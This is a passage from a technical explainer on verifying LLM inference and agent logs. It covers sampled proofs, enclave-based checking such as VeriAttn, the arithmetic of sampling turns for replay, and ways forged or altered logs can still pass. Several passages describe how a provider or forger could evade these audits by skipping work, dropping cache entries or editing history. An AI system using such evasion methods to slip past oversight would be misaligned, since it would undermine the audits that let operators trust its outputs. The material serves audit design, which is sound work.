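The proof also checks only a random sample of the computation, so at the default settings a provider can skip just under half of the work in a category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money on a large scale, such as by running a cheaper model. Lowering the tolerated share to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Even then, a provider could change one important word in a long answer without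 being detected.

Song excludes several other cases. The first version doesn't cover text written by other models, such as compaction summaries, unless the provider commits to those models separately. It doesn't check whether a tool's output was true. It can also fail to detect when a server drops cache entries that receive very little attention. In a test with Qwen3-4B at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the proof observed only the attention outputs, a provider that knew exactly which entries to drop could have saved 34 to 55% of the computation while staying within the rounding limits.

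### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or change. It can sign a statement identifying the program it is running, and a customer can check the signature against the chip maker's keys. Some newer graphics processors include an enclave. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for running a model this way on NVIDIA's H100.

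VeriAttn, which Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, works with any graphics processor. The graphics processor does most of the attention computation, and an enclave on the main processor checks the results. For matrix multiplication it can use a shortcut. To check that $Y = WX$, the enclave picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

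$$Yr = W(Xr)$$

apart from rounding. This needs only products of a matrix and a vector, which are much cheaper than multiplying two large matrices, and a wrong $Y$ is very unlikely to pass. The enclave separately checks the exponentials in the attention formula.

In tests on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier enclave design at processing a 6,000-token prompt, and 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast at generating 10,000 tokens. These figures don't show how much slower it is than an ordinary server. Unlike a sampled proof, the enclave can check every answer as the server produces it.

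| Method | Measured cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | 0.3 to 1% of throughput, and 400 to 900 times normal inference time for an audited request | The enclave that runs the prototype's checks, and that the provider can't recognise audit requests |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds to prove five chunks and 46 seconds to verify them | The source of the random choice, and whoever generated the proof system's parameters |
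| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds on a graphics processor to prove one response | The cryptography, the published rounding limits and, for this run, an outside source of randomness |
| Enclave on a graphics processor | About 20% overhead | The chip maker's keys, firmware and protection against leaks |
| VeriAttn | Slower than ordinary serving, but about 100 times as fast as zkLLM | The main processor's maker and the program inside the enclave |

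Trusting an enclave also means trusting the program it runs. If that program shortens the conversation before passing it to the model, the hardware will correctly confirm that it ran the program, and the log can still show the full conversation.

### How many turns to replay

Replaying every turn would be expensive, so an operator may want to check a random sample. Let $p$ be the fraction of turns that diverge from the log, $d$ the probability that the check detects a divergent turn, and $n$ the number of turns checked. For a large log, the chance of finding at least one divergence is

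$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

If 1% of turns diverge and the check always detects them, checking 300 random turns gives a chance of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, of finding at least one. If the check detects only half of them, each random turn has a 0.5% chance of revealing a divergence. The chance of finding at least one in 300 turns is then $1 - 0.995^{300}$, or about 78%, and reaching 95% takes about 600 turns.

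| Turns that diverge | Detected when checked | Chance of finding one in 300 turns | Turns needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 78% | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Guo and colleagues use the same formula for a provider that cheats on a tenth of requests and a detector that catches 1% of those cases. The chance of catching the provider on any one sampled request is again 1 in 1,000, so the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 requests.

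Cankaya estimates the computation needed for 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three server processors for a day, and imitating a graphics processor's rounding would increase that at least tenfold. A large provider could afford this.

False alarms limit the method more than compute does. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 300 turns without a divergence produce three false alarms on average, which matches the number of real divergences in the first row of the table. The operator should treat an alarm as a reason to run a stricter check, such as an exact replay.

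The operator should sample individual turns from the whole log. Anthropic's misrouted requests tended to stay on the same wrong server for the rest of the conversation, so 300 turns taken from 20 conversations could easily miss a fault that affected 1% of all turns. The operator should also lock the log before drawing the sample, for instance by sending the latest hash of a hash-chained log to an outsider, so that nobody can repair the selected entries afterwards.

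Random sampling is unlikely to catch a rare, targeted change. Suppose an agent's log has a million turns, 200 of which delete something, and an intruder altered the model's state for one of those 200. A random sample of 300 turns has a 0.03% chance of including the altered turn. Replaying all 200 deletions takes fewer replays and is certain to include it. An operator should therefore replay every turn with serious consequences and randomly sample the rest to find widespread faults.

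### False logs that pass

A turn can also pass its replay even when the log is wrong. The replay tests whether the output was likely given the logged input, so it can't expose a difference that had no effect on the output. Suppose a cache fault has removed the rule against deleting billing tables, and the user asks for a list of tables. The agent gives the same list with or without the rule, so the replay passes. The fault becomes visible only when the agent does something the rule would have prevented. A fingerprint is more likely to reveal it earlier, because the internal numbers can differ even when the output is the same.

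An investigator who suspects a particular difference can replay the turn with and without it and compare how probable the logged output is. In the vLLM example, the server had removed the logged reasoning in which the model picked 742. Suppose the model then answered 318, and the replay gave that answer a probability of 0.00001 with the reasoning in the prompt and 0.002 without it. The answer would be 200 times as likely if the reasoning was missing, so the investigator should then look for a record that the server removed it.

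If an input was edited before the model received it, replaying the edited input reproduces the output without revealing the edit. In spring 2026, Claude Code's client repeatedly sent requests to clear earlier reasoning. Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and inference systems were unaffected, and a replay of the prompts that the model received would also have passed, because the answers were correct for those prompts. Another change that caused complaints in that period came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed the change on April 7. A replay at medium effort would have matched the log without revealing that users had previously been getting high effort.

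A forger with access to the model can edit the history, generate a new answer from it and log both. A replay would then match the log on every token, seed and fingerprint. To expose the forgery, the investigator needs a copy or hash of the original that the forger couldn't change, such as the application's own record of what it sent and received.
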